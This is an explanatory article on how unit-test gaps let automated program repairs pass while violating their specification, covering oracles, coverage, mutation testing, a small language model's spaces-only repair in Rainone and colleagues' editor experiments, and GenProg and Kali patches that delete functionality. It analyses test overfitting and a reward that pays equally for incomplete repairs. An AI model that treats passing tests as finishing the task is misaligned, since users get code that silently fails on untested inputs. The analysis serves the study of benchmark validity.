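# Unit-test gaps that let a repaired program pass while violating its specification

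## What passing a test suite shows about a program

A coverage gap is a required program behaviour that none of the program's tests checks. Such gaps matter a great deal in automated program repair, which builds tools, including language models, to fix buggy programs without a human programmer. In a survey of the field, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) describe a repair task as having two inputs, a buggy program and a criterion of correctness. The criterion is usually a test suite, a finite set of tests, at least one of which fails on the buggy program. The tool must change the program until every test passes. Researchers compare repair models on shared sets of tasks called benchmarks, which generally count a repair as correct if the program passes every test. But the user wanted a program that works on every input, and the tests cover only some inputs.

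The specification is what the program is required to do, whether stated as an English sentence, a bug report or a formula. A unit test runs one small piece of the program, often a single function, on a chosen input and checks the result. The check is normally an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass, which compares the program's output with an expected output written or computed beforehand. In Python, `assert absolute(3) == 3` is a complete unit test, where the 3 in brackets is the input and the 3 on the right is the expected output.

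The test oracle is whatever decides whether a test passes or fails. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, observes that decades of work have gone into generating test inputs automatically and much less into judging the outputs. A test suite can go wrong in either task.

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, reserve the word "specification" for the true requirements of the software, which a written document may get wrong. Someone judging a benchmark relies mostly on the written task, so some verdicts about what the task requires remain a matter of judgement.

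### The programs that a suite accepts

Let $X$ be the set of valid inputs and, for each input $x$, let $S(x)$ be the set of outputs that the specification allows. Often $S(x)$ has one member, but a task that asks for any shortest route between two towns may allow several. A program $P$ is correct if

$$P(x) \in S(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

A test suite picks finitely many inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. For each one, the assertion lets through some set of outputs $E_i$. The suite accepts $P$ if

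$$P(x_i) \in E_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

If each $E_i$ contains all of $S(x_i)$, every correct program passes. When the task allows only one output per input, this condition means that the expected outputs are right. Such a suite nearly always accepts some wrong programs too. For example, a correct program still passes after someone adds a line that makes it return a wrong output on a single untested input. This is impossible only if the suite tests every input for which the specification rules out any output. A tester can do that for a function of two true-or-false values, but not for a function of arbitrary text.

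An absolute-value function shows how little it takes. The specification asks for the size of any whole number without its sign. Suppose the buggy program returns `-x` for every `x`, and the suite checks only that 3 gives 3 and that 7 gives 7. Both tests fail. A repair tool then produces this:

```python
def absolute(x):
    return x
```

The repaired function passes both tests, which the buggy version failed, but it is wrong on every negative number. The repair fixed the results for positive numbers but broke those for negative numbers, which the buggy version had handled correctly.

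A patch (a set of edits to a program) is plausible if the edited program passes every available test, and correct if that program meets the specification. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) make the same distinction in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, but their definition of "plausible" is slightly stricter. It requires the program to produce correct output on every input in the suite, which is more than some tests check. Test overfitting occurs when a repair passes the tests that a tool used to produce or select it but fails on other required behaviour. Gao and colleagues attribute it to test suites being incomplete specifications.

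To close the gap for good, a tester would need a finite set of inputs such that any program matching the intended function on those inputs matches it everywhere. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states this goal and points out that, outside trivial classes of programs, the problem is formally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case.

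Goodenough and Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their proof needs a rule for choosing tests that is both reliable and valid, properties that Zhu, Hall and May explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. The rule is reliable if a program that passes one test set satisfying the rule passes every such set. It is valid if, for every error, some test set satisfying the rule reveals that error. If the rule has both properties, a program that passes one of these sets passes them all, including any that would reveal an error, so the program has no errors. The proof is sound, but researchers soon recognised that no computable rule has both properties.

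### Errors in both directions

The `return x` repair is a wrong acceptance because it passes the tests but violates the specification. A wrong rejection is the reverse, where a program meets the specification but fails a test. Many papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" for these.

Staats and colleagues define the matching properties of an oracle. On a given test, an oracle is complete if it passes every program that behaves correctly there, and sound if it passes only such programs. In the notation above, completeness means that $E_i$ contains $S(x_i)$, and soundness means that $E_i$ lies inside $S(x_i)$. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since an oracle that passes everything is complete. Their example of an incomplete oracle expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334 in an application where that accuracy is adequate. They say that oracles are rarely sound in practice, because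 an oracle may check only part of what a program outputs or stores. Even with sound oracles, passing the suite shows only that the program is correct on the inputs tested. A suite can therefore accept a wrong program because it omits an input on which the program fails or because its assertion on a tested input is too loose.

The same test suite can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. Suppose the absolute-value task requires only the correct numeric value, but the tester compares printed text, as in `assert str(absolute(3)) == "3"`. A program that handles negative numbers properly but returns 3.0 fails, while the `return x` program still passes. On a benchmark, the two kinds of error can offset each other in the total score even though individual programs are misjudged. Tightening an assertion to prevent wrong acceptances can also create wrong rejections.

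### What a test must do to expose a fault

Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, give three conditions that must hold in sequence before a fault causes a visible failure. The input must make the program execute the faulty code, that code must put a wrong value into the program's data, and the wrong value must survive until it affects the output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) recounts that Ammann and Offutt later added a fourth condition, that the oracle must observe the part of the final result that is wrong. The four conditions are usually called reachability, infection, propagation and revealability.

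Richardson and Thompson (1987), in *An Analysis of Test Data Selection Criteria Using the RELAY Model*, work through a small program in which the line `X := U * V` should read `X := B * V`. Later, if A is at least B, the program computes `W := X * B` and outputs W. With U = 2, B = 3, V = 5 and A = 4, the program computes X as 10 instead of 15 and outputs 30 instead of 45. If V is 0, the faulty line still runs, but X is 0 in both the faulty and correct versions, so the output is correct. Along this path, a test exposes the fault only when U differs from B, A is at least B, and neither V nor B is zero. Richardson and Thompson use the term "coincidental correctness" for a run that executes a fault but shows no error, and they describe it as extremely common.

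The positive-only tests of `return x` don't meet the infection condition, because the faulty line computes the right value each time a test executes it. Revealability can fail even when the output is clearly wrong. Qi and colleagues found acceptance tests that checked only whether the program had finished with exit code 0, which conventionally signals a normal ending, and not what the program had output.

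### Code coverage and coverage of requirements

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, whether or not they check the result. (A branch is one of the possible outcomes of a decision such as an `if`.) It therefore measures only reachability, not the other three conditions. The one-line `return x` has full coverage after a single test, whether measured by lines, branches or complete paths through the code. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that testing all of a program's statements, predicates or paths is not usually enough.

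Missing code is harder to detect with coverage. Google's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives an example in which a function call can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or success. The program handles the fatal error and treats anything else as success. Tests for the fatal error and for success execute all of the code. A third test, for the recoverable error, does not increase coverage, but it is the only one that exposes the bug. A repaired string function that replaces spaces but not the commas and dots also named in its task has the same defect, because it has no line for commas that a coverage tool could report as unexecuted.

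It also matters which program one measures. Here is a correct version of the absolute-value function:

```python
def absolute(x):
    if x < 0:
        return -x
    return x
```

The positive-only suite never executes `return -x` in this correct version, and a coverage report would show that. The same suite reaches 100% coverage on the faulty repair. A benchmark designer who has a correct solution can therefore use its coverage to find gaps that the repair's coverage would not show, but only where the solution gives the requirement its own line or branch.

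Zhu and colleagues distinguish program-based criteria, which measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, from specification-based criteria, which check whether the tests exercise each identified feature of the requirements. Here, a coverage gap means that the tests miss such a feature or that their assertions fail to check it properly. Such a gap can exist at any level of code coverage.

### Probing a suite for gaps

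Input classes are groups of inputs that the specification treats alike, such as the negative numbers, zero and the positive numbers for `absolute`. In Ostrand and Balcer's *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, a test engineer derives tests by analysing the specification. One common way is to split the inputs into classes and test at least one input from each. According to the textbook chapter *Functional Criteria*, this assumes that a program either succeeds on every input in a class or fails on every one.

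A program may handle inputs differently even when its specification treats them alike. The specification for a lookup table, for example, makes no distinction among new entries, but a program that stores them in a hash table runs different code when two entries hash to the same slot. Tests drawn only from the specification may never cause such a collision, so they complement tests drawn from the code but do not replace them.

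A mutant is a deliberately altered copy of a program, and a test that fails on a mutant is said to kill it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, not counting equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program. No algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants, so Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) leave them in the count in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, reasoning that they are few.

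Three mutants of the correct `absolute` illustrate how the mutation score is calculated. Changing `x < 0` to `x > 0` makes the function return −3 for 3, so the positive-only suite kills that mutant. Changing `return -x` to `return x` reproduces the faulty repair, which survives. Changing `x < 0` to `x <= 0` has no effect for whole numbers, because minus zero is zero, so that mutant is excluded from the score. The score is therefore one out of two, and adding a test on −4 would raise it to two out of two. Whether a high mutation score or high code coverage predicts that a suite will catch real faults is a separate empirical question.

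Mutation testing originally assumed that programs are written by competent programmers, whose mistakes leave a program close to a correct one, so it makes sense to test against nearby alternatives. Budd and colleagues gave up on proving correctness and tried to show instead that a program that passes is either correct or "pathological", meaning that its writer was not a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task. There is no basis for this assumption when a repair tool tries one edit after another and stops at the first that passes. A language model presumably falls between such a tool and a competent programmer, since it also reads the task.

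Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and examining where their outputs differ. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) used it on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, because the tester doesn't have to work out the right answer to millions of generated tests. A difference may not be a bug, because two compilers can disagree and both be right where the C language standard allows more than one behavior. If both programs make the same mistake, no difference appears.

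### Where tests come from

The tests in benchmark suites come from several sources. Task authors may write them by hand, often a few per task. Crowd workers, paid by the piece, may write the task, the solution and the tests together, so one person's misreading can end up in all three. Project developers write tests for their own software, typically along with a code change. Those tests served people who understood the bug, and Qi and colleagues warn that a suite suitable for human developers may not suit a repair system that has less context.

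Test generators, which now include language models, can produce thousands of inputs, but each input still needs an expected output. A common shortcut is to run the reference solution, which is the benchmark's own answer, and record what it returns. McKeeman notes that a tool can automatically check that a result has not changed, but that this check is useful only if the recorded result was right. If the reference solution mishandles an empty list, the generated test will pass repairs that make the same mistake and fail those that handle the list correctly.

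## A small model's repair that replaces spaces but not commas or dots

In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) trained small language models to repair short Python functions. In one example from the paper, the task was to replace every space, comma and dot in a string with a colon. The repaired function replaces only the spaces, but it passed all three of the task's tests and so counted as correct.

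### The editor, the tasks and the repair rates

Large models often do better on hard problems if they first write out some reasoning, but training small models to do the same has proved difficult. Rainone and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research had small models write something more limited, a series of text-editor commands that they call a Chain-of-Edits. They tried it on three of Meta's Llama models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

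The editor shows the program with numbered lines. On each turn the model issues one command, which can add, replace or delete a line, replace a word within a line, or exit. After each edit the editor runs the task's unit tests and shows the new program with the test results below it. If an assertion fails, the results include the code of that test. If every test passes, the feedback is empty. The model writes no reasoning, so the record of a repair includes its edits but not its reasons for them. To succeed in the final evaluation, the model had to reach a program that passed every test and then exit, all within ten turns.

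The exercises came from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of short programming problems, each with a description, a reference solution and a few tests. To get broken programs, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 100 solutions to each problem. They kept up to 20 different failing solutions per problem, each as a separate repair task. A solution that replaced only spaces would have passed the tests, so it could not have been one of the broken programs.

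The final evaluation used 1,317 tasks, which probably come from no more than 90 problems. The researchers took the tasks from MBPP's evaluation split, and the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Mostly Basic Python Problems*, lists 90 problems in the validation split.

Training had two stages. In the first, the models imitated 35,223 artificial demonstrations. A script made each one by damaging a reference solution with one to five random changes, then undoing them one at a time with editor commands, so every demonstration ended at the reference solution. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the models attempted real repair tasks and training made the commands that earned a reward more likely. The goal in this stage was to pass the tests, which a program could do without resembling the reference solution.

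The researchers compared the editor with two other methods. In the direct-answer method, the original model saw three worked examples and then wrote the whole repaired program. For the written-reasoning method, they trained the model on s1K, a set of 1,000 problems with full written reasoning. The table gives the share of the 1,317 tasks that each method solved on a single attempt and in at least one of four attempts.

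| Model | Editor, one attempt | Editor, four | Written reasoning, one attempt | Written reasoning, four | Direct answer, one attempt | Direct answer, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.82% | 11.0% | 0.15% | 0.53% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 3B | 13.8% | 19.0% | 1.44% | 5.24% | 6.9% | 12.0% |
| 8B | 21.7% | 32.7% | 23.3% | 46.2% | 33.4% | 42.9% |

In the paper's main results table, the editor helped the two smaller models and hurt the largest one. An appendix table described as repeating the direct-answer results gives different numbers, such as 0.15% and 0.53% for the 1B model instead of 1.3% and 3.1%. All six of its figures for these tasks match the main table's written-reasoning results, so someone probably copied the wrong columns. The paper's discussion fits the main table, because it says that training on s1K made the two smaller models worse than direct answering, whereas the appendix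 figures would show no difference.

### What the reward paid for

The model received 1.0 on any turn that took the program from failing at least one test to passing them all. It lost 0.5 for a command that broke the editor's syntax, and 0.5 if the program already passed and the model did anything other than exit. Let $p_t$ be 1 if the program passes every test after turn $t$ and 0 otherwise. Let $b_t$ be 1 if the command on that turn is malformed, and $e_t$ be 1 if the command is to exit. The reward for the turn is then

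$$r_t = p_t(1 - p_{t-1}) - 0.5\,b_t - 0.5\,p_{t-1}(1 - e_t).$$

Consider three ways of handling the colon task, using only well-formed commands:

| What the model does | Reward by turn | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces spaces only, then exits | 1.0, 0 | 1.0 |
| Replaces spaces, commas and dots in one edit, then exits | 1.0, 0 | 1.0 |
| Replaces spaces only, adds commas and dots in a second edit, then exits | 1.0, −0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

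An incomplete repair that passes the tests earns as much as a complete one. Worse, a model that corrects its own omission after the tests pass loses half its reward. The penalty is obviously meant to stop the model from changing a finished program, but passing the tests was the only sign that a program was finished.

The training algorithm, a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples four attempts at the same task and favours those that earn more than the group's average. If one attempt handles only spaces and another handles all three characters in a single edit, both earn 1.0, so training favours them equally.

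Rainone and colleagues also tried two other task rewards. One was based on the change in the share of tests that passed. The other added a small bonus when the program's text became more similar to the reference solution, and was the only reward to use anything besides the tests. The all-or-nothing reward performed best, but they measured performance with the same kind of tests. They also used tests to choose which saved version of each model to evaluate. The paper doesn't measure whether training made incomplete repairs more common, but other experiments on visible tests address that question.

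### The accepted repair

The task asks for a function that replaces every space, comma or dot in a string with a colon "by using regex". A regex, or regular expression, is a pattern for finding pieces of text, and Python provides a module called `re` for working with them. This is the first of the three tests:

```python
assert fill_spaces('Boult Curve Wireless Neckband') == 'Boult:Curve:Wireless:Neckband'
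```

The other two inputs are `Stereo Sound Sweatproof` and `Probass Curve Audio`. All three strings consist of letters and single spaces. The model's prompt contained the description and the tests, and the editor's feedback on the broken program repeated the tests because all three had failed. The function's name, `fill_spaces`, also refers only to spaces. Among the requirements the model received, commas and dots appeared only in the task description.

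The 1B model replaced line 4 of the program, which produced this:

```python
import re
def fill_spaces(s):
    s = s.replace(" ", ":")
    return s
```

All three tests passed, the feedback was empty, and the model exited on its second turn. It earned the full 1.0 under the reward above.

In an appendix, Rainone and colleagues point out that the repair "technically does not fully align with the MBPP task" because it never replaces commas or dots, and that the unit tests don't check for this. The automatic evaluation hadn't flagged the problem, so they apparently found it by comparing the program with the task description.

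It is unclear what line the model replaced in the broken program, and why that line failed. In the machine-converted text of the paper, the line is `s = re.sub(r'([, .])', r':', s)`, which replaces spaces, commas and dots. It would pass all three tests, yet all three failed according to the recorded feedback. Spacing in the converted text is unreliable. For example, the second test's expected output has a space after each colon, which the accepted repair could not have produced. This uncertainty doesn't affect the verdict on the repair, since the researchers describe the repair's fault themselves.

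### Inputs that would have exposed the gap

Splitting the inputs into classes, as in Ostrand and Balcer's method, makes the omission easy to see. The description names three characters, so each should have at least one test. Strings with adjacent separators are also worth testing, as are strings with another punctuation mark that the function should leave unchanged.

| Class | Example input | Correct output | Output of the repair | In the original tests? |
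|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | `a b` | `a:b` | `a:b` | Yes |
| Comma | `a,b` | `a:b` | `a,b` | No |
| Dot | `a.b` | `a:b` | `a.b` | No |
| Adjacent separators | `a, b` | `a::b` | `a,:b` | No |
| Other punctuation | `a-b` | `a-b` | `a-b` | No |

Code coverage doesn't reveal this gap. A single test gives the repaired function 100% line coverage. Measuring coverage on a correct solution doesn't help either, because the natural solution is a single call, `re.sub(r'[ ,.]', ':', s)`, where the square brackets mean "any one of these characters". A test with only spaces therefore executes the code for commas and dots too.

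Mutants of that call are more informative. Five small changes to its pattern each produce a function that violates the description on some input:

| Change to the correct pattern | Pattern | Output on `a, b.` | Do the original tests kill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct) | `[ ,.]` | `a::b:` | Not a mutant |
| Omit the space | `[,.]` | `a: b:` | Yes |
| Omit the comma | `[ .]` | `a,:b:` | No |
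| Omit the dot | `[ ,]` | `a::b.` | No |
| Omit the comma and the dot | `[ ]` | `a,:b.` | No |
| Merge adjacent separators | `[ ,.]+` | `a:b:` | No |

The original suite kills one mutant out of five, a mutation score of 20%. The surviving mutant that omits both the comma and the dot gives the same output as the accepted repair on every string. Adding one test, with the input `a, b.` and the expected output `a::b:`, kills all five.

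A test should kill the mutant that merges separators only if the description requires one colon per character. That is the natural reading of an instruction to replace all occurrences, though a strained reading could let "a colon" cover a comma and the space after it. w3resource's *Python*, a page from a site of programming exercises, sets nearly the same task and supports the natural reading. Its sample input is "Python Exercises, PHP exercises." and its sample output has two colons in a row where the comma and space were. Used as a test, that input would also kill all five mutants. One of the page's suggested variations requires a regex, which makes it even more similar to the MBPP task.

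A score of five out of five covers only the mistakes on the list. Python's `re.sub` can take a limit on the number of replacements, and a version limited to three passes both the original suite and the new test because none of those strings has more than three separators. The w3resource sentence has five, so it catches the limit. But it would not catch the pattern `\W`, which matches any character other than a letter, a digit or an underscore. A function using `\W` gives the expected output on every string mentioned so far except `a-b`, where it wrongly turns the hyphen into a colon. A programmer could easily write this pattern while trying to match "separators", and catching it requires a test from the class of other punctuation.

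### The demand for a regular expression

The accepted repair also ignores the instruction to use a regex. It keeps `import re` but never calls the module. The researchers' note mentions only the failure to replace commas and dots, which better test inputs could have caught. No set of inputs would have revealed the missing regex.

To see why, take a function that does the whole job without a regex:

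```python
def fill_spaces(s):
    return s.replace(" ", ":").replace(",", ":").replace(".", ":")
```

Chaining calls like this is a common technique, which Anthropic's *How to replace multiple characters in a string in Python* (2025) demonstrates on a different string. Chained replacements can interfere with each other if one call inserts a character that a later call replaces. Here every call inserts a colon and none replaces colons, so the function returns exactly what the regex version returns on every string. An input-output test checks only the returned value, so no set of such tests can distinguish the two functions. The instruction to use a regex restricts how the program computes its output but doesn't limit $S(x)$, the set of allowed outputs for an input $x$.

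Checking the method means reading the source code or observing which functions the program calls, and such checks can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a program. A search for `import re` would accept the 1B model's repair. A search for a call to `re.sub` would accept a program that discards the call's result. The same search would reject `":".join(re.split(r"[ ,.]", s))`, which uses a regex to split the string at each separator and joins the pieces with colons. A human reader would judge all of these correctly, but reading 1,317 repairs is much slower than running them.

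Someone learning regular expressions needs a solution that uses one, while someone who just wants the text converted may not care. The accepted repair is wrong for both because it doesn't replace commas or dots. The chained version is wrong only if the instruction about regex counts as a requirement.

Comparing returned values also misses other requirements, though some of them can be checked by running the program. A tester can time a function, measure its memory use or capture what it prints. Another MBPP task in the paper is to write a function "to print check" whether a triangle is scalene, meaning that all its sides differ. The tests check only the returned value, so a function that printed the right answer and returned nothing would fail, even though it followed the wording more literally than one that passed.

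### When the description and the tests disagree

In the colon task, any function that follows the description passes the tests, so the model could have replaced commas and dots too and still passed. Rainone and colleagues also describe a task where the tests conflict with the description. The description specified the sum of an integer's factors, and the starting program computed that sum correctly but failed the tests. The 8B model trained on written reasoning inferred from the tests that the intended task involved prime factors, and wrote a program that passed.

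Going by the description alone, the tests wrongly rejected the starting program. Rainone and colleagues instead treat prime factors as "the actual task", which implies that the description was wrong. That seems reasonable, since a program that followed the description could not pass, and the tests were consistent enough for the model to work out what their writer wanted. But it means that you can't always get the specification from the description alone.

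Tests can also add a requirement that the description leaves out. A third MBPP task in the paper asks for the cheapest path through a grid of costs, from the top left corner to a given position. Its first test uses this grid, with the bottom right corner as the destination:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |

The expected answer is 8, from the path 1, 2, 2, 3, which takes a diagonal step between the two 2s. Without diagonal steps, the lowest possible total is 11. The description doesn't mention that diagonal steps are allowed, so a model that ignored the tests would have to guess.

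Reading the tests for clues is therefore sensible in this benchmark, and sometimes necessary. A model goes wrong when it treats the tests as the whole task and ignores parts of the description that they don't cover. On the colon task, both approaches pass every test. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, list poor alignment between instructions and tests among the problems of MBPP. They also object that programs need the test cases to get the function's name and arguments right. Their adapted version, MBUPP, rewords descriptions to remove ambiguity and evaluates each program on several sets of assertions.

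### How far the case affects the repair rates

The results table reports rates of plausible patches, and the colon repair shows that a plausible patch in this experiment can be wrong. It doesn't show how often that happens. Rainone and colleagues printed it as a short, instructive example and did not draw it at random from the accepted repairs. They don't say whether it is one of the 1,317 test tasks.

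The 1B model's rate of 7.82% corresponds to 103 accepted repairs. If the spaces-only repair is one of them, removing it would lower the rate to 7.74%. But the benchmark can contain up to 20 broken starting programs for the same problem, all judged by the same three tests. If the model had made the spaces-only repair from all 20, removing those repairs would lower the rate to 6.3%. This is the worst case for a single problem, and nothing in the paper indicates that it occurred.

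Other tasks in the paper have gaps that are just as easy to find. The scalene tests use triangles with sides (6, 8, 12), (6, 6, 12) and (6, 15, 20). A function that compares only the first two sides passes all three tests but wrongly calls a triangle with sides (6, 8, 8) scalene. In the path task, every test asks for the bottom right corner of a three-by-three grid, so a function that ignores the requested position and always goes to that corner passes. The paper reports no repair that made either mistake. Still, it prints only a handful of tasks and three of them have gaps, which suggests that the colon task is not an isolated case.

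The reported rates are upper limits on the rates of correct repair only if the tests never reject a correct program. The factor task shows that whether this condition holds depends on whether the description or the tests define what is correct.

A few wrongly accepted repairs would probably not change the paper's main conclusion. With a single attempt, the 1B model solved about 17 tasks by direct answering and 103 with the editor. Even if all 17 direct answers were right, 86 of the editor's accepted repairs would have to be wrong to erase that advantage. The 8B results are less secure. With four attempts, written reasoning beat direct answering by 3.3 percentage points, or about 43 tasks. Three problems with 20 starting programs each could account for that difference, so a gap in the tests for two or three problems might reverse the order if it let through more wrong repairs from one method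 than from the other.

Comparing the accepted programs with their descriptions would give an actual count instead of these bounds. For the 1B model, this would mean reading 103 functions of a few lines each, but the paper reports no such review.

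## Repair tools before language models: GenProg and its successors

The spaces-only repair dates from 2025, but researchers had already found the same problem in repair tools without language models. GenProg, one of the best known, repairs C programs by making random edits and keeping those that help the program pass its tests. In a 2012 evaluation, it produced patches for 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each. In 2015, Qi and colleagues found that its patches were correct for only two of those bugs.

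### How GenProg searched for a patch

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, and Gao and colleagues describe the search, which goes roughly as follows:

1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each test executes. It aims its edits at statements that the failing tests execute, and above all at those that the passing tests do not.
2. It creates a population of altered programs. Each alteration deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaces one statement with such a copy.
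3. It runs each altered program on the tests and scores it by a weighted count of the tests it passes.
4. It picks programs for the next round at random, favouring high scores. It then joins the first part of one program to the second part of another and makes further random edits.
5. It stops when a program passes every test or the time runs out. If it has found a patch, it removes the edits that the program doesn't need in order to pass.

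GenProg inserts only statements that already exist in the program, on the assumption that a program with a mistake in one place probably does the same thing correctly elsewhere. An insertion works only if the right statement exists and GenProg puts it in the right place, whereas a deletion requires neither. If the failing test only requires that the program not crash, and no other test checks what the crashing code did, deleting that code makes the program pass every test.

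The tests came from the projects themselves. GenProg's developers searched the version histories of eight open-source C programs for changes that made a program pass a test it had previously failed. That test exposed the bug, and the tests that already passed represented the behaviour to preserve. A script ran each test and reported to GenProg whether the program had passed, so the search depended on the script as much as on the test. Qi and colleagues found that some scripts checked only the exit code.

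### The published patches and Kali

Qi and colleagues re-examined the published patches of GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair makes the same kinds of edits as GenProg but picks them at random instead of evolving a population of candidate patches. AE tries possible edits in a fixed order. The researchers counted how many bugs had a plausible patch, in their stricter sense, and how many had a correct one.

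They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, makes an `if` condition always true or always false, or inserts a `return` to end a function early. Kali was a useful baseline because nobody would expect such a tool to repair much.

| Tool | Bugs with a published patch | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
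| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | New tool | 27 | 3 |

The number of bugs fixed fell from 55 to 2 for two reasons. For 37 bugs, GenProg's patched programs gave wrong output on inputs in the test suite, and the test scripts did not detect the errors. For another 16, the output on those inputs was correct, but the patch was still wrong.

Kali did at least as well as the other tools on both counts, so on this benchmark the ability to insert and replace code brought no measurable gain in correct repairs. Most of the published patches were equivalent to deleting functionality. Deletion is occasionally the right fix, as Kali's three correct patches show, but a test suite that rarely checks for missing behaviour will also accept many incorrect deletions.

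### A patch that stops a chart from being drawn

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, give an example from jKali, a Java version of Kali. The bug comes from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real bugs in Java projects, each with the developers' tests and their own fix. In the charting library JFreeChart, drawing a pie chart that had no dataset threw an exception, meaning that the program stopped with an error. jKali's patch added one line at the top of the drawing method:

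```java
public void draw(...) {
    if (true) return;
    ...
```

The method now returns at once, so it can't throw the exception. It can't draw a pie chart either. (The `if (true)` is there because Java refuses to compile code that follows a bare `return`.)

The test that had exposed the bug creates a chart without a dataset, calls `draw` and passes if no exception occurs. Another test, which does the same with a dataset that contains an empty value, passed before the patch and still passes, although the chart is no longer drawn. Both tests call the method that the patch disables, so the gap is in their assertions, not their inputs. Comparing the drawn image with an expected one would have shown that the patch was wrong.

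Xiong and colleagues found a way to catch some patches like this without knowing the correct output. A correct patch should barely change how a passing test runs, so they compared the sequence of statements each test executed before and after the patch. Here the patch makes the second test do almost nothing instead of drawing a chart. On 139 patches from five tools, their full method, which also generates new inputs, rejected 56.3% of the incorrect patches and none of the correct ones.

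### Student programs with two test suites

Qi and colleagues had to judge each patch individually. Smith and colleagues automated the judgement by giving every program two independent test suites, one to guide the repair and one to evaluate the result.

Large projects rarely have two thorough test suites, so the researchers used homework from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. The researchers collected 998 distinct buggy versions from the students' submissions.

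The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment text, with one input from each input class. The researchers built the other suite with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program to find inputs that reach each part of it. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand until the suite covered every branch. Each suite had 6 to 10 tests per program.

They then ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) with one suite and evaluated the patches with the other. The patches were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them, and TrpAutoRepair often made such programs worse. Trimming unnecessary edits from the patches did not reduce overfitting.

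Overfitting fell as the coverage of the guiding suite rose. The instructor's suites also led the tools to better patches than the KLEE suites did, even though the KLEE suites had more tests (53 in total, against 42). One likely reason is that KLEE generated inputs to reach the branches of the instructor's solution, and a student's program can go wrong at a point where that solution has no branch.

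The students' own fixes also overfitted, so the problem isn't limited to automated search, and it can occur even when programmers can't see the tests. The students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and each time they learned how many of the instructor's tests had passed but not what the tests were. Their fixes often failed on the independent suite, and the tools did no worse than the students.

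A second suite of ten tests or fewer also has gaps, so some patches that passed both suites were probably wrong too. Results on tiny programs by beginners may also not carry over to professional software. However, other tools did badly on the same programs. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) cites a study by Le and colleagues in which 73% to 81% of patches overfitted on these assignments and a second set of C programs.

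### Incomplete fixes and regressions

A patch can overfit in two ways, which Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, define by dividing the inputs according to what the buggy program did. Let $B$ be the inputs on which the buggy program was wrong and $C$ the inputs on which it was right. With $P'$ for the patched program and $S(x)$ for the allowed outputs, as before:

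- The fix is incomplete if $P'(x) \notin S(x)$ for some $x$ in $B$.
- The patch introduces a regression if $P'(x) \notin S(x)$ for some $x$ in $C$.

The only fault in the `return x` repair of the absolute-value function is a regression on negative numbers. jKali's patch also causes a regression, because it stops the library from drawing pie charts that it used to draw.

Xiong and colleagues describe an incomplete fix by Nopol, a tool that repairs the conditions in Java `if` statements. A text-replacement method crashed when one of its lists contained an empty element. Nopol changed the method to run the crashing loop only when the parameter `repeat` was true. `repeat` happened to be false in every failing test and true in every passing one. A call with an empty element and `repeat` true still enters the loop and crashes.

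The distinction matters when closing coverage gaps with automatically generated tests, because the buggy program is the only one available during a repair to supply the expected outputs. Its outputs are right on $C$ and wrong on $B$.

Yu and colleagues show the consequences with a small function that should return x + 1 when x is between 1 and 7, and x − 1 otherwise. The buggy version wrongly returns x − 1 for 5, 6 and 7. Two different sets of developer tests could lead a repair tool to two different wrong conditions:

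| Developers' tests | Condition the tool might find | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| f(0) = −1, f(1) = 2, f(7) = 8, f(10) = 9 | `x > 0 && x < 10` | Regression on 8 and 9 |
| f(0) = −1, f(1) = 2, f(6) = 7, f(8) = 7 | `x > 0 && x < 7` | Incomplete fix, still wrong on 7 |

In the first case, a test generated from the buggy program's output on 8 asserts that f(8) = 7, which is correct and rules out the faulty condition. In the second case, a test generated the same way for 7 asserts that f(7) = 6. That output is the bug itself, so the faulty patch passes.

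### What generated tests did for Nopol

Nopol turns the tests into logical constraints and uses a solver to find a condition that satisfies them all, instead of trying random edits. Yu and colleagues added constraints from generated tests one at a time. If Nopol could no longer find a patch within the time limit, they assumed the new test encoded buggy behavior as correct and discarded it.

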